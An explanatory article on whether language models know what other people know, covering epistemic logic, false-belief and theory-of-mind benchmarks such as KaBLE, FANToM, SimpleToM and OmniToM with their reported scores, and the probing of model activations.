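# Whether language models have reliable knowledge of what others know

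## What it means to know what someone else knows

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. People use language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer questions, draft letters and write software. Much of this work depends on what someone else knows. Explaining a tax form requires judging what the reader already understands, and writing up a meeting for a colleague who missed it requires judging what she has heard elsewhere. Sometimes a model's output includes an explicit claim about what others know, as when a model under test writes that the people testing it already know the answer.

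Second-order knowledge is knowledge of what someone knows or does not know. Someone who knows that Ann knows a shop closes at six has second-order knowledge, while someone who knows only the closing time does not. A model that knows Ann has not heard about a new closing time also has second-order knowledge. Logicians write Kₐp for "Ann knows that p" and nest the operators, as in KₘKₐp, for "the model knows that Ann knows that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) classes such formulas as higher-order attitudes, meaning attitudes about some agent's attitude.

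### What it is not

Second-order knowledge does not require knowing the fact itself. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, Zoe stands outside a yard that may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither. The hen always clucks, the dog never barks, and Zoe has sharp ears but cannot see in. On the usual formal account, she knows whatever holds in every situation that her information leaves open, so she knows whether there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. An observer who knows all this about Zoe and the animals' habits, but has no idea what is in the yard, can still say that Zoe knows whether there is a hen and does not know whether there is a dog. *Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021) treats this possibility as an essential feature of the concept of knowledge. For example, one can say "Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper" without knowing where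 to buy one.

Knowing a fact does not tell you who else knows it. *Naïve epistemics* (Bio and Khemlani, 2026) illustrates this with a card problem. Toni knows that if there is an ace in the deck, then there is a queen. There is an ace. It follows that there is a queen, but not that Toni knows this, because she may not know there is an ace. Bio and Khemlani call the mistaken conclusion that she knows an "omniscience error". A language model with a whole story or case file in its input can make the same error about any person mentioned there.

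Some philosophers have held that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it (KₐKₐp), or at least could find out by reflecting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* connects the dispute over this claim to a disagreement about whether good grounds for a belief must be open to reflection. If they must, a person can check whether she has them. If a belief can count as knowledge because a reliable process produced it, she may know something without being able to tell that she does. Colin Radford's quiz-taker Albert looks like such a case. He thinks he is guessing when he dates Queen Elizabeth's death to 1603, but he once learned the date and gets most of the other questions right. Timothy Williamson also argues that someone can know something without knowing that she knows it. On his account, people gain and lose knowledge gradually,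 and near the boundary the belief that one knows could too easily have been false to count as knowledge.

A person can know something without anyone else being in a position to know that they do. If Ann knows the closing time, other people can know that she does only if they have evidence of it.

In practice, predicting what someone will do often stands in for second-order knowledge. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a computational model of how an observer works out what an agent believes. In the model, what the agent sees changes its beliefs, and its beliefs and goal together make some actions likelier than others. The observer reasons backwards from the actions to the beliefs. Someone who knows exactly what Ann knows, but not what she wants, cannot say what she will do. A prediction can also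 be right without any information about what she knows. If Ann has walked past the shop at half past five every weekday for a year, that record is enough to predict that she will do so on the next weekday, whether or not she has ever noticed the opening hours.

### What the word "know" claims

The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, Ann knows that the shop closes at six if and only if it does close at six, she believes that it does, and she has adequate grounds for believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out each condition in turn.

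The truth condition makes "know" what linguists call a factive verb: someone can know that p only if p is true, whereas one can believe what is false. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody has ever known that it is, however sure they felt. In symbols, Kₐp → p. Applying the rule twice shows what it does to second-order claims:

KₘKₐp → Kₐp → p

If a shop closes at five, Ann does not know that it closes at six, and a model cannot know that she does. A model that believes the shop closes at six and says Ann knows this is wrong about Ann as well as the shop. Allan Hazlett has argued that people ordinarily use "know" more loosely, since they will say that a crowd "knew" the home team would lose even though it came back and won. Most epistemologists regard such remarks as exaggeration.

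Saying that John didn't know today was a holiday also normally implies that it was one. Ying and colleagues accordingly define "does not know that" to mean that a proposition is true and the agent does not believe it. "Knows whether" leaves the answer open, so it is the better wording for asking a model about Ann without revealing the closing time.

Belief here means having settled the question, not just leaning toward an answer. Knowledge also requires grounds, which distinguish it from a lucky guess. A man who flips a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. But people can know something without being able to argue for it. Most people know that five plus five is ten and have never tried to justify it.

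A belief can meet all three conditions and still not be knowledge. Phillips and colleagues describe John, who believes there is a house key in his pocket. The key he has in mind fell out as soon as he put it in, but another key, which he forgot long ago, is in his other pocket. His belief is true and he had reason to hold it, yet it seems wrong to say that he knows. Nearly all epistemologists accept that such examples defeat the traditional analysis, and no replacement has won general agreement. The three conditions are still a good list of what to check before crediting anyone with knowledge.

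People often say that someone knows something when they mean only that the person believes it and it is true. If friends are planning a surprise party for Eugene and one of them asks whether he knows, she wants to find out whether he has heard about it, and the quality of his evidence doesn't matter. John Hawthorne gives the example of a teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The answer seems to be the number who would write "Vienna". Some philosophers accept this as a second, lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief, and others call it loose talk. Ying and colleagues' formal definition of "knows that" is lightweight in this way, because it requires true belief but no grounds for it. Any measurement of a person's knowledge that counts correct quiz answers also uses the lightweight sense.

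### Stating, acting and representing

A model can display second-order knowledge in what it states, in what it does, and in what goes on inside it. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stating from acting with a pair of questions. Sally is in one room while Anne puts milk in a box in another. We can ask a model what Sally thinks is in the box, or we can tell it that Sally wants some milk and ask whether she will go to the box or start looking for milk. The first question draws the model's attention to Sally's point of view, while the second leaves the model to work out unaided that her point of view matters.

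Acting on second-order knowledge also includes how the model treats the people it serves. A model might correctly state that a new employee will not know the office acronyms, then fill her welcome letter with them. A model that spells out every acronym for every reader will treat the new employee well, but without distinguishing her from anyone else.

Representation is harder to observe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a given piece of information from those activations, such as whether Sally saw the milk go into the box. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information in some form. But the model may not use it to produce its answer, and the probe may have picked up only a correlate, such as the distance between Sally's name and the word "milk". A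 model may also answer correctly because the story closely resembles one in its training data, with nothing in its activations that keeps track of Sally.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. This passage is text the model has produced, though it can look like a view of the model's internal workings. A line in it such as "the user doesn't know this yet" therefore needs the same checking for accuracy as the model's other statements.

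### Evidence and ground truth

What a model can know about anyone depends on the information it receives during training and use. In pre-training, developers adjust the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they have it produce answers, which are scored, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Once in use, the model receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company running the service, followed by whatever the user writes.

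The best evidence of what someone knows is usually in the conversation. A user may indicate it directly, for example by writing "I have never filed a tax return", or the operator may state in the system prompt that all users are nurses. Training data can also contain evidence about particular people and organisations. For example, a company that published a report on a fault in its product presumably knew of the fault by then. Failing that, a model can use general knowledge of such people, for instance that nurses know what a normal pulse is. Yang and colleagues define "implausible knowledge" as knowledge that a person's physical location, social status or experience would not plausibly give them, which suggests asking where the person was, what position she holds and what has happened to her.

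The remaining source is analogy with oneself, which humans rely on heavily. According to *The Projective Way of Knowing*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, people tend to assume that others know what they know, a generally useful habit that misleads them when they apply it uncritically. A language model has more reason for caution because it was trained on far more text than any person could read. The analogy also requires the model to judge correctly what it knows, and its ability to introspect in this way is in doubt.

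Checking a claim about what someone knows requires an independent record of what they knew. This is easiest with fictional characters, because the writer decides what they see and hear. That is one reason research relies so heavily on false-belief tests, in which something changes while a character is not looking.

It is harder to establish what real people know. Researchers can quiz a user and compare her answers with the model's estimate, but ordinary conversations produce no such record. Other models are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can ask them the same question a thousand times. The results can still be hard to interpret, since a model that answers correctly seven times in ten, or only under one wording, does not clearly know or not know the answer. A model's estimate of what its evaluators, the people who test it, knew can be checked if they wrote that down beforehand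 and are willing to release it. The evidence of what developers know is in internal messages and documents that outsiders seldom see and to which the model has no special access.

### Measuring reliability

One correct answer about Ann may be luck, like a correct guess about a coin toss, and a lucky guess is not knowledge. Reliability can only be judged over many cases, and the obvious way of counting them can be badly misleading.

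Suppose a manager knows 80 of 100 facts about her company, and a model has to say of each fact whether she knows it. A model that always answers "she knows" is right 80 times, an accuracy of 80%. It has not told a single known fact from an unknown one. Balanced accuracy exposes this by averaging the success rate on the facts she knows with the success rate on the facts she does not:

(80/80 + 0/20) ÷ 2 = (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%

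Suppose a manager knows 80 of 100 facts. A model that always answers "she knows" is 80% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on known and unknown facts, is only 50%, which is what tossing a coin would give on average. A model that correctly identifies 60 of the 80 known facts and 15 of the 20 unknown ones has a lower plain accuracy of 75%, but its balanced accuracy is also 75%, and it is a much better guide to what the manager still needs to hear. If a new manager knows only 30 of the 100 facts, the model that always answers "she knows" drops to 30% accuracy, while its balanced accuracy stays at 50%, because its answers give no information about what either manager knows.

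If a model gives probabilities, we can also measure its calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the person knows about 70% of the facts to which it gives a 70% chance of being known. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave an 80% chance to each of the first manager's facts would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish the facts she knew from those she didn't.

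## Telling knowledge from belief and from truth

Suppose a model is asked whether Ann knows that the shop closes at six. To answer, it has to distinguish whether the shop closes at six, whether Ann believes it does, and whether she knows it does. The answers are usually the same, because most of what people believe about shop hours is true and they learned it in an ordinary way. A model that treats these as one question will therefore be right most of the time, and only cases where the answers differ can reveal the mistake.

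### The KaBLE benchmark

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) presents KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions on such cases, divided into 13 tasks and built on statements that are clearly true or clearly false. In the simplest task, the model has to say whether a statement p is true. Other tasks attribute p to the user ("I believe that p") or a third person ("James believes that p"), and the model has to say whether p is true or whether that person believes it. A last group nests one person's knowledge inside another's. When the question is about the user's belief, the model can answer yes, no or undeterminable.

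One of the false statements is that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. (It was Urban II, and the rulers were Muslim.) Suppose a user writes that she believes this and then asks, "Do I believe this?" The right answer is yes, because she has just said so, whether or not the belief is true. A model that replies "No, it was Urban II" corrects the history but wrongly denies that she holds the belief, even though there would be nothing to correct if she didn't. A helpful assistant would probably tell her that she does believe it and that it is mistaken.

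Suppose a user says "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe p?" A model that ignores her statement and only checks whether p is true will answer correctly when p is true and incorrectly whenever p is false. Even if p is true, her statement doesn't establish that she *knows* p, because that also depends on her grounds for believing it.

The models did much worse on false beliefs. GPT-4o confirmed that the user held a belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. Suzgun and colleagues' 2024 preprint reports average accuracy across models of 80.7% on third-person tasks and 54.4% on first-person ones, even though the user had stated her belief directly.

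The journal version of November 2025 covers 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models from GPT-4o (May 2024) onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was Mary's rather than the user's, accuracy fell by 1.6% for the newer models and 15.5% for the older ones. The newer models could also sort true statements from false with about 91% accuracy. So they could usually tell that p was false and say that Mary believed it anyway, but they were less reliable when the believer was the user.

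Companies have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the percentages are out of date. The mistake is easy to make, and at least one news service made it while reporting the study. The models were correcting users' false beliefs when the question called for acknowledging them, but Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* says they failed to "correct" those beliefs. Nature Asia gives the example of a mental health doctor, who often needs to recognise a patient's false belief to diagnose and treat the patient.

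### Recursive items

KaBLE's recursive items start from a sentence such as "James knows that Mary knows that p". Because "know" is factive, this sentence implies that Mary knows p and that p is true. On the usual formal account, James knows p as well, since p is true in every situation where Mary knows it. The sentence does not settle whether Mary knows that James knows, since he may, for example, have read her notes without telling her.

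Suzgun and colleagues scored these items only where p is true. That is sensible, because if p is false, the opening sentence is false too, and a model could reasonably either reject it or accept it for the sake of the question. But it also means that a model asked whether p is true can ignore James and Mary and answer correctly from what it learned about p in training. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the models had no robust grasp of the rule that knowledge requires truth, but the recursive scores can't show whether that is right.

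Scores also depend on which answers are marked correct. In a recursive task that Suzgun and colleagues call awareness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0% in the text of the preprint and 100% in its table of results, because only the table counts "undeterminable" as correct. The model evidently gave that answer every time. Higher-order theory-of-mind tests put similar questions in stories, so a model can reason from events as well as words.

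### A missing concept or a habit of correcting

A model that fails to acknowledge a user's false belief may not understand that people can believe falsehoods, or it may understand this but check facts out of habit, since an assistant should usually catch errors. The third-person scores already support the second explanation. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026) reports an experiment that addresses the question more directly.

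Nguyen and Salim gave KaBLE's "Do I believe that p?" task to ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They replaced "believe" with each of 18 expressions, including "am certain", "was told" and "seriously doubt", and tested every model on 500 true and 500 false statements with every expression. The right answer is always yes, because the question repeats the user's own words.

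With "believe", accuracy was on average 28 percentage points higher on true statements than on false ones. The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain". With "seriously doubt" the gap reversed, and the models were 14 points better at confirming that a user doubted a false statement than a true one. In each case the models tended to answer as if she had asked whether she was right.

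The five largest models were at least 73% accurate on both true and false statements when the user said she was between 0% and 80% confident. When she said she was 100% confident, their accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 percentage points. Since these models can confirm that someone is 80% confident of a falsehood, they probably have the idea of a mistaken belief. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that people, like models, are more likely to attribute a false belief when the verb is "thinks", which does not imply truth.

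Nguyen and Salim also had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sort 9,000 chains of thought by main strategy. In 42.9% of them, the main strategy was to check whether the statement was true. On false statements, these chains led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, against 75.8% for the rest. This correlation could arise because some prompts encourage both fact-checking and wrong answers, so they also varied the instructions. One added sentence reminded the model to answer the question about the user's stated belief and not to check facts. Averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction to check facts lowered it to 37.2%.

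The models differed widely. These are results for six of them with the verb "believe":

| Model | True statements | False statements | False statements, told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

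Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had probably been interpreting the question as being about p itself, since it is unlikely to have acquired the concept of false belief from one sentence of instruction.

However, the correct answer is always "yes", so an instruction that only made the models more agreeable would also raise their scores. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different places in the list of options, which rules out a preference for option (A) but not for the word "yes". They suggest that later work include questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which an agreeable model would get wrong.

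Nguyen and Salim's experiment on attention has a better control. Attention is how a model weights earlier words as it produces each new one. When a statement was false, all ten models gave it more weight before wrong answers than before correct ones, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. When Nguyen and Salim reduced this weight while the model wrote its answer, Llama 3.1 8B confirmed 71% of beliefs in false statements, up from 59%. Its accuracy when asked whether those same statements were true fell only from 83% to 80%. If it had simply become more likely to say yes, that accuracy should have fallen much further, because the right answer was no. But none of the other nine models improved by more than about one percentage point, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse.

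So the evidence points more to a habit of correcting than to a missing concept, at least in these models. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models or conversations of more than one turn. The habit is still a serious fault in a model that reports what people think, because it causes errors when somebody is mistaken, which is often when others most need to know what that person believes. A perfect score would not prove much about whether a model has the concept, because a model can confirm a belief just by noticing that the question repeats the user's sentence. In 16.8% of the chains of thought, the model did little more than that.

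### When a true belief is not knowledge

KaBLE does not vary a person's grounds for her belief, so a model that treated knowledge as just true belief could pass. Ying and colleagues built that simplification into LaBToM, their model of an observer. Participants watched animations of a player searching for keys hidden in boxes, and rated how likely various statements about the player's beliefs were to be true. When Ying and colleagues translated the statements into LaBToM's formal language by hand, its ratings had a correlation of about 0.8 with people's for most kinds of statement (1 would be a perfect match), but only 0.31 for statements about what the player had known at the start.

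One animation suggests why. The player walks past boxes 1 and 2 towards box 3, apparently sure of what is inside. Before the player opened it, people tended to agree that the player did not know which box contained a red key. LaBToM's ratings leaned the other way, because the player clearly had a belief that could well have been true. Ying and colleagues think people expect someone who knows something to have seen it or to have some other justification. That is plausible but rests on little data, since only 20 of the 228 sentences that participants wrote about the player's initial beliefs made a claim about knowledge or ignorance.

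GPT-4o rated the same statements and, on the whole, matched people's judgements much less closely than LaBToM did. On the initial-knowledge statements, however, it scored 0.51 when given an image and a description of the player's moves. That score may be noise, since it fell to 0.31 when Ying and colleagues added examples of human ratings.

Looking is not always enough for knowledge. John's case, with the forgotten second house key, is what philosophers call a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper. New Statesman's *Thought experiment 3: the Gettier problem* (2024) describes Smith, who mistakes a large dog in a field for a sheep while a real sheep grazes behind it. The eighth-century Buddhist writer Dharmottara had a similar case, in which someone mistakes a swarm of insects above a cooking fire for smoke and correctly concludes that there is a fire.

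A model asked about Smith should say that there is a sheep in the field, that Smith believes there is, and that he has some reason to believe it. Whether it should say that he *knows* is less clear. Most philosophers would say he doesn't, but by LaBToM's definition he does. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) discusses Crispin Sartwell's view that true belief is enough for knowledge. On that view, a lucky guess isn't knowledge because it doesn't meet the standard for belief. Smith is not guessing, so he seems to know. Ordinary people judge some Gettier cases much as they judge plain ignorance, and others much as they judge plain knowledge. A single answer about whether Smith knows therefore can't show that a model has misunderstood the word "know".

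A pair of stories would be more informative. In one, Smith is looking at the sheep, and in the other he is looking at the dog with the sheep behind it. He has the same true belief in both, so a model that attributes knowledge to him only in the sheep story is responding to his grounds, or at least to some difference in the wording. It could then predict what Smith will believe after the sheep wanders off. If he was looking at the sheep, he will see it go and stop believing that there is one in the field, but if he was looking at the dog, he will keep the belief and be wrong. A model that tracked only that Smith had a true belief could not predict this difference.

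## Tracking what a character could know

If Smith believes there is a sheep in the field and the sheep wanders off unseen, the belief becomes false. Psychologists have used false-belief tests built on this pattern since the 1980s.

The best-known version is about two sisters. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out. While she is away, Anne puts it under the couch. The experimenter asks where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it. Passing requires both answers to be correct, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman explain in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Someone who says "under the couch" and "on the table" has followed the story and kept Sally's view of the room separate from their own.

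Unlike the users in KaBLE, Sally never says what she believes, so a model has to work it out from what she saw and missed. A careful test also includes a version in which Sally watches Anne move the sandwich, so the right answer becomes the couch. Without that version, a model that always named the first hiding place would get full marks.

### The dispute over the classic tests

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that language models could pass theory-of-mind tests. In the published version of his study (2024), he gave 11 models stories about moved objects and misleading containers, such as a bag labelled "chocolate" that holds popcorn. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone intending it, or the classic tests do not measure it.

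Tomer Ullman replied the same month by making small changes to the stories. If the bag is transparent, for example, the character can see the popcorn, so the label should not mislead her. Most people would handle a change like this easily, but it made the model he tested answer incorrectly.

Hu and Sosa, writing with Ullman two years later, think the two sides were partly addressing different questions. Positive results show that a model's answers match people's, while researchers alter the stories to test whether the model reaches those answers in a similar way. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it senses a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition, but nobody would say it had recognised itself.

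A model's method matters to people relying on its answers mainly because it determines which new cases the model will get right. A model that has only memorised Sally's story won't be reliable about other characters. Hu and colleagues caution that altered stories can be harder for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. They also warn that companies may train later models on the published alterations, which would correct the models' answers to those stories without fixing the underlying weakness.

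Sean Trott and colleagues used a stricter design in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022). They wrote 12 new stories, which could not have been in any model's training data, and made 16 versions of each. The character was present when the object was moved in half of the versions and absent in the rest. They also varied which location the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last, in case the model just repeated one of them. Each passage stopped before its final word, as in "John looks for the book in the …", and they compared the probabilities that a version of GPT-3 gave to the two locations. The probabilities depended on whether the character had been present, but less strongly than people's responses did.

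*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* repeats this experiment with 41 open-weight models. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. All of the models were small by current standards and had to complete a sentence without reasoning first, so the experiment is better evidence about how much of the human ability could come from exposure to language than about what current assistants can do.

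### Assuming ignorance, and nesting minds

A model can also do well on these tests if it tends to assume that people don't know things. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. GPT-4 models matched or beat people on false beliefs, but struggled to recognise a faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful without knowing it. LLaMA2 beat people only on faux pas, and this advantage proved illusory when the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know. They suspect that LLaMA2 is biased towards attributing ignorance, which gives the right answer in a faux pas. GPT-4 seems to have scored low because it avoided committing to an answer, not because it failed to work out what the speaker knew.

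Higher-order tests nest one character's state of mind inside another's. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) define order as the number of states of mind in a sentence, so "I think that you believe that she knows" has order three. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about states of mind, from order two to order six, and ten about plain facts. Half of the statements were true, so LaMDA, an older Google model that answered "true" every time, scored 50%.

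GPT-4 scored 89% on the statements about states of mind, and people scored 90%. Street and colleagues collected over 29,000 responses and based the human score on the more common answer to each statement. A typical individual would probably have scored lower, so nearly matching the majority was a strong result for a model tested in January 2024.

They also report that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at order six, 93% to 82%, but their statistical test found no significant difference there. People's lead at order five, 98% to 82%, was significant. Each order has only 14 different statements, and GPT-4 did much worse at order four (73%) than at order six, so some of the variation between orders may reflect particular statements more than depth of nesting.

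### Several questions about one gap

A true-or-false answer is easy to get right by luck. FANToM, a benchmark that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, guards against this by asking several questions about the same gap in someone's knowledge. The model reads a whole conversation in which someone leaves, the others discuss something, and the person who left may come back. It then has to say what the absent person believes about the topic, who could answer a question about it, and who has access to a particular piece of information. These answers all depend on who was present for that discussion, so the strictest score gives credit only if a model gets every question in the set right. People scored 87.5% on this measure, and the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3%.

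In a 2026 re-run on 174 of the 870 sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. A language model marked the answers, whereas the original benchmark used cruder text-matching. Fairer marking may account for some of the rise, but probably not most of it.

The newer models did best when they had to choose between two accounts of what one person believed, and noticeably worse when they had to list everyone who knew something. They sometimes credited people with knowledge they lacked and sometimes missed knowledge they had. In one conversation, Nathaniel arrives after Josue has talked about volunteering in a village in Ecuador, but Claude Opus 4.8 credited Nathaniel with knowing about it. In another, GPT-5.5 did not credit a participant with knowing something he had heard, apparently because he had said nothing to confirm it.

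Some answers marked wrong are defensible. In one story, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina comes in later, and Collin greets Nina as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there. A model answered that he believes she does know, which makes sense if he has mistaken her for Elena.

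### From what someone knows to what they will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models use knowledge that they can state. In one two-sentence story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. The story doesn't mention that Mary cannot see into the can, so the model has to infer that from its general knowledge of cans.

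The benchmark has 1,147 such stories, set in places such as hospitals, schools and offices. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators approved in every respect.

GPT-4o mini answered 93% of the questions about awareness correctly, but only 41% of those about behaviour and 22% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so the last two scores are worse than guessing. The model usually predicted that someone like Mary would report mould she couldn't see. Several larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, scored above 95% on awareness and at least 30 percentage points lower on behaviour. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored higher than these on behaviour, at 84.1%.

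The awareness scores are weaker evidence than they look because the main character is unaware in every story. The right answer to the first question is always no, so a model biased towards attributing ignorance would score 100%. The low behaviour scores are harder to excuse. Details in a story usually turn out to matter, so a model trained to continue text may predict that the mould will be discovered. That could be a good guess about the plot, but it is a poor way to predict what Mary will do, since she doesn't know about the mould.

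*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota et al., 2026) asks models to write out what every character in a story believes. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model can correctly say that Bob will look in the box and still be wrong about what he thinks Alice believes. Bob didn't see her move the ball, so he should think she also believes it is in the box.

The benchmark uses 895 stories and has two stages. In the first, a model lists the facts of a story and each character's beliefs. Its score combines the share of its statements that match a reference list with the share of the reference list it recovered. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6%. In the second stage, the model receives the reference list and labels each entry in seven ways, including whether it is true, how the character came to believe it, and whether it is private to one character,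 shared by some, or public. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 86%.

Who has access to the information was among the hardest labels to get right. Ten models scored between 56% and 75% on it, while most of them scored above 90% on how deeply the beliefs were nested. Some of the access errors may only be confusions between "shared" and "public", and most models did worse when "shared" was the right label. In the first stage, the models also identified the facts of a story more reliably than they identified who believed them.

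The absolute scores in the first stage mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and on 21 stories that people had also annotated, its lists scored only 73% against the human ones. When Bawatneh and colleagues used a different model to judge which statements matched, scores rose by 14 to 19 percentage points. But their comparison between listing beliefs and answering ordinary questions is useful. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs and last at answering multiple-choice questions about the same stories. They also found models that answered every question about a story correctly but recorded that a character knew of an event that happened in her absence. So a correct answer about where Bob will look is not good evidence that a model would get the rest of his knowledge right.

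### Implausible knowledge

Sally's story contains two possible places for the sandwich, which hints that the characters may have different beliefs about where it is. Yang and colleagues remove that hint by using stories with a fact that never changes and that one character could not plausibly know.

In one story, Mark is hurrying through a park with his dog, Rufus. He throws a stick into the trees and waits. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls Rufus, who has not brought the stick back. Will Mark look for Rufus or call 911 to save the injured person?

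The correct answer depends on recognizing that one sentence describes a place Mark cannot see. He knows only that his dog, Rufus, has not returned. Checking the time and calling the dog show impatience rather than fear, so he will look for Rufus. If he finds him, he will also find the injured person and will probably call 911 then. A model that chooses 911 straight away has attributed the narrator's information to Mark. The mistake is easy to make because anyone who did know about the injured person ought to call for help.

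Yang and colleagues made 500 questions like this from stories on two fiction websites. GPT-5 picked out or inserted the fact and drafted the two possible actions. Human annotators then checked the results and removed any sentence that said outright that the character didn't know. For a second task, Yang and colleagues took 500 consistent stories and rewrote one event in each to create a plot hole where a character uses knowledge they could not have, such as a stranger's name at first sight. The model has to say whether each of the 1,000 original and rewritten stories is consistent. Guessing gives 50% on both tasks.

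| | Next action | Sound stories accepted | Plot holes detected | Plot-hole task overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 82% | 70% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 88% | 48% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 28% | 86% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 35% | 82% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 93% | 27% | 60% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 58% | 85% | 30% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 10% | 51% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 23 percentage points below people at predicting the next action, and most open-weight models scored close to chance. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5 scored 57% at low effort and 58% at high effort. The models did about as badly when they described the next action in their own words, so the multiple-choice format did not cause the failures.

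In the plot-hole task, sound and faulty stories are equally common, so overall accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy. By this measure, some of the high figures in the middle columns mean little. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar overall scores but make opposite errors. GPT-5.4 accepts nearly every story and misses most plot holes, while Gemini 3 Pro finds most plot holes but also objects to 72% of the sound stories. An editor could not rely on either model to check whether a character knows too much.

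The human scores come from two people, who answered 50 questions in each task. Their score of 92% at predicting the next action is consistent with a true rate of about 81% to 97%, which is well above every model. For the plot-hole task, the range is about 63% to 86%, which includes Claude Opus 4.5's 68%. So people are clearly better at predicting the next action, but these data don't show that they are better than the best model at finding plot holes. The faulty stories are also about 600 words long, and people overlook things too.

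Yang and colleagues then told the models to pay attention to what each character knows. Accuracy at predicting the next action rose by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. The researchers conclude that models do not yet understand how people's actions depend on what they know, but a model without this understanding could hardly benefit from a reminder to use it. The gain looks more like the one Nguyen and Salim got by telling models not to check facts, where the models had the ability but often failed to apply it.

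The right answer to every next-action question is what a character who doesn't know would do, so a reminder about knowledge could raise accuracy just by making models assume ignorance. But the same reminder also raised accuracy by 12.6 points on the plot-hole task, where a model cannot raise its overall score by favouring one answer. Adding next-action questions in which the character does know, such as one where Mark hears a cry for help, would show how much of the first gain comes from better tracking of what characters know.

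The unprompted scores are the better guide to ordinary use, because someone who asks a model to draft a message to a colleague will seldom think to tell it to track what the colleague has heard. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest models in these tests, and companies have since released stronger ones. Given how far FANToM scores rose in three years, models will probably surpass 69%.

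### What the activations contain

When a model gives Mark the narrator's information, it may have no record of Mark's own view, or it may have one and not use it. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for such records inside Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model.

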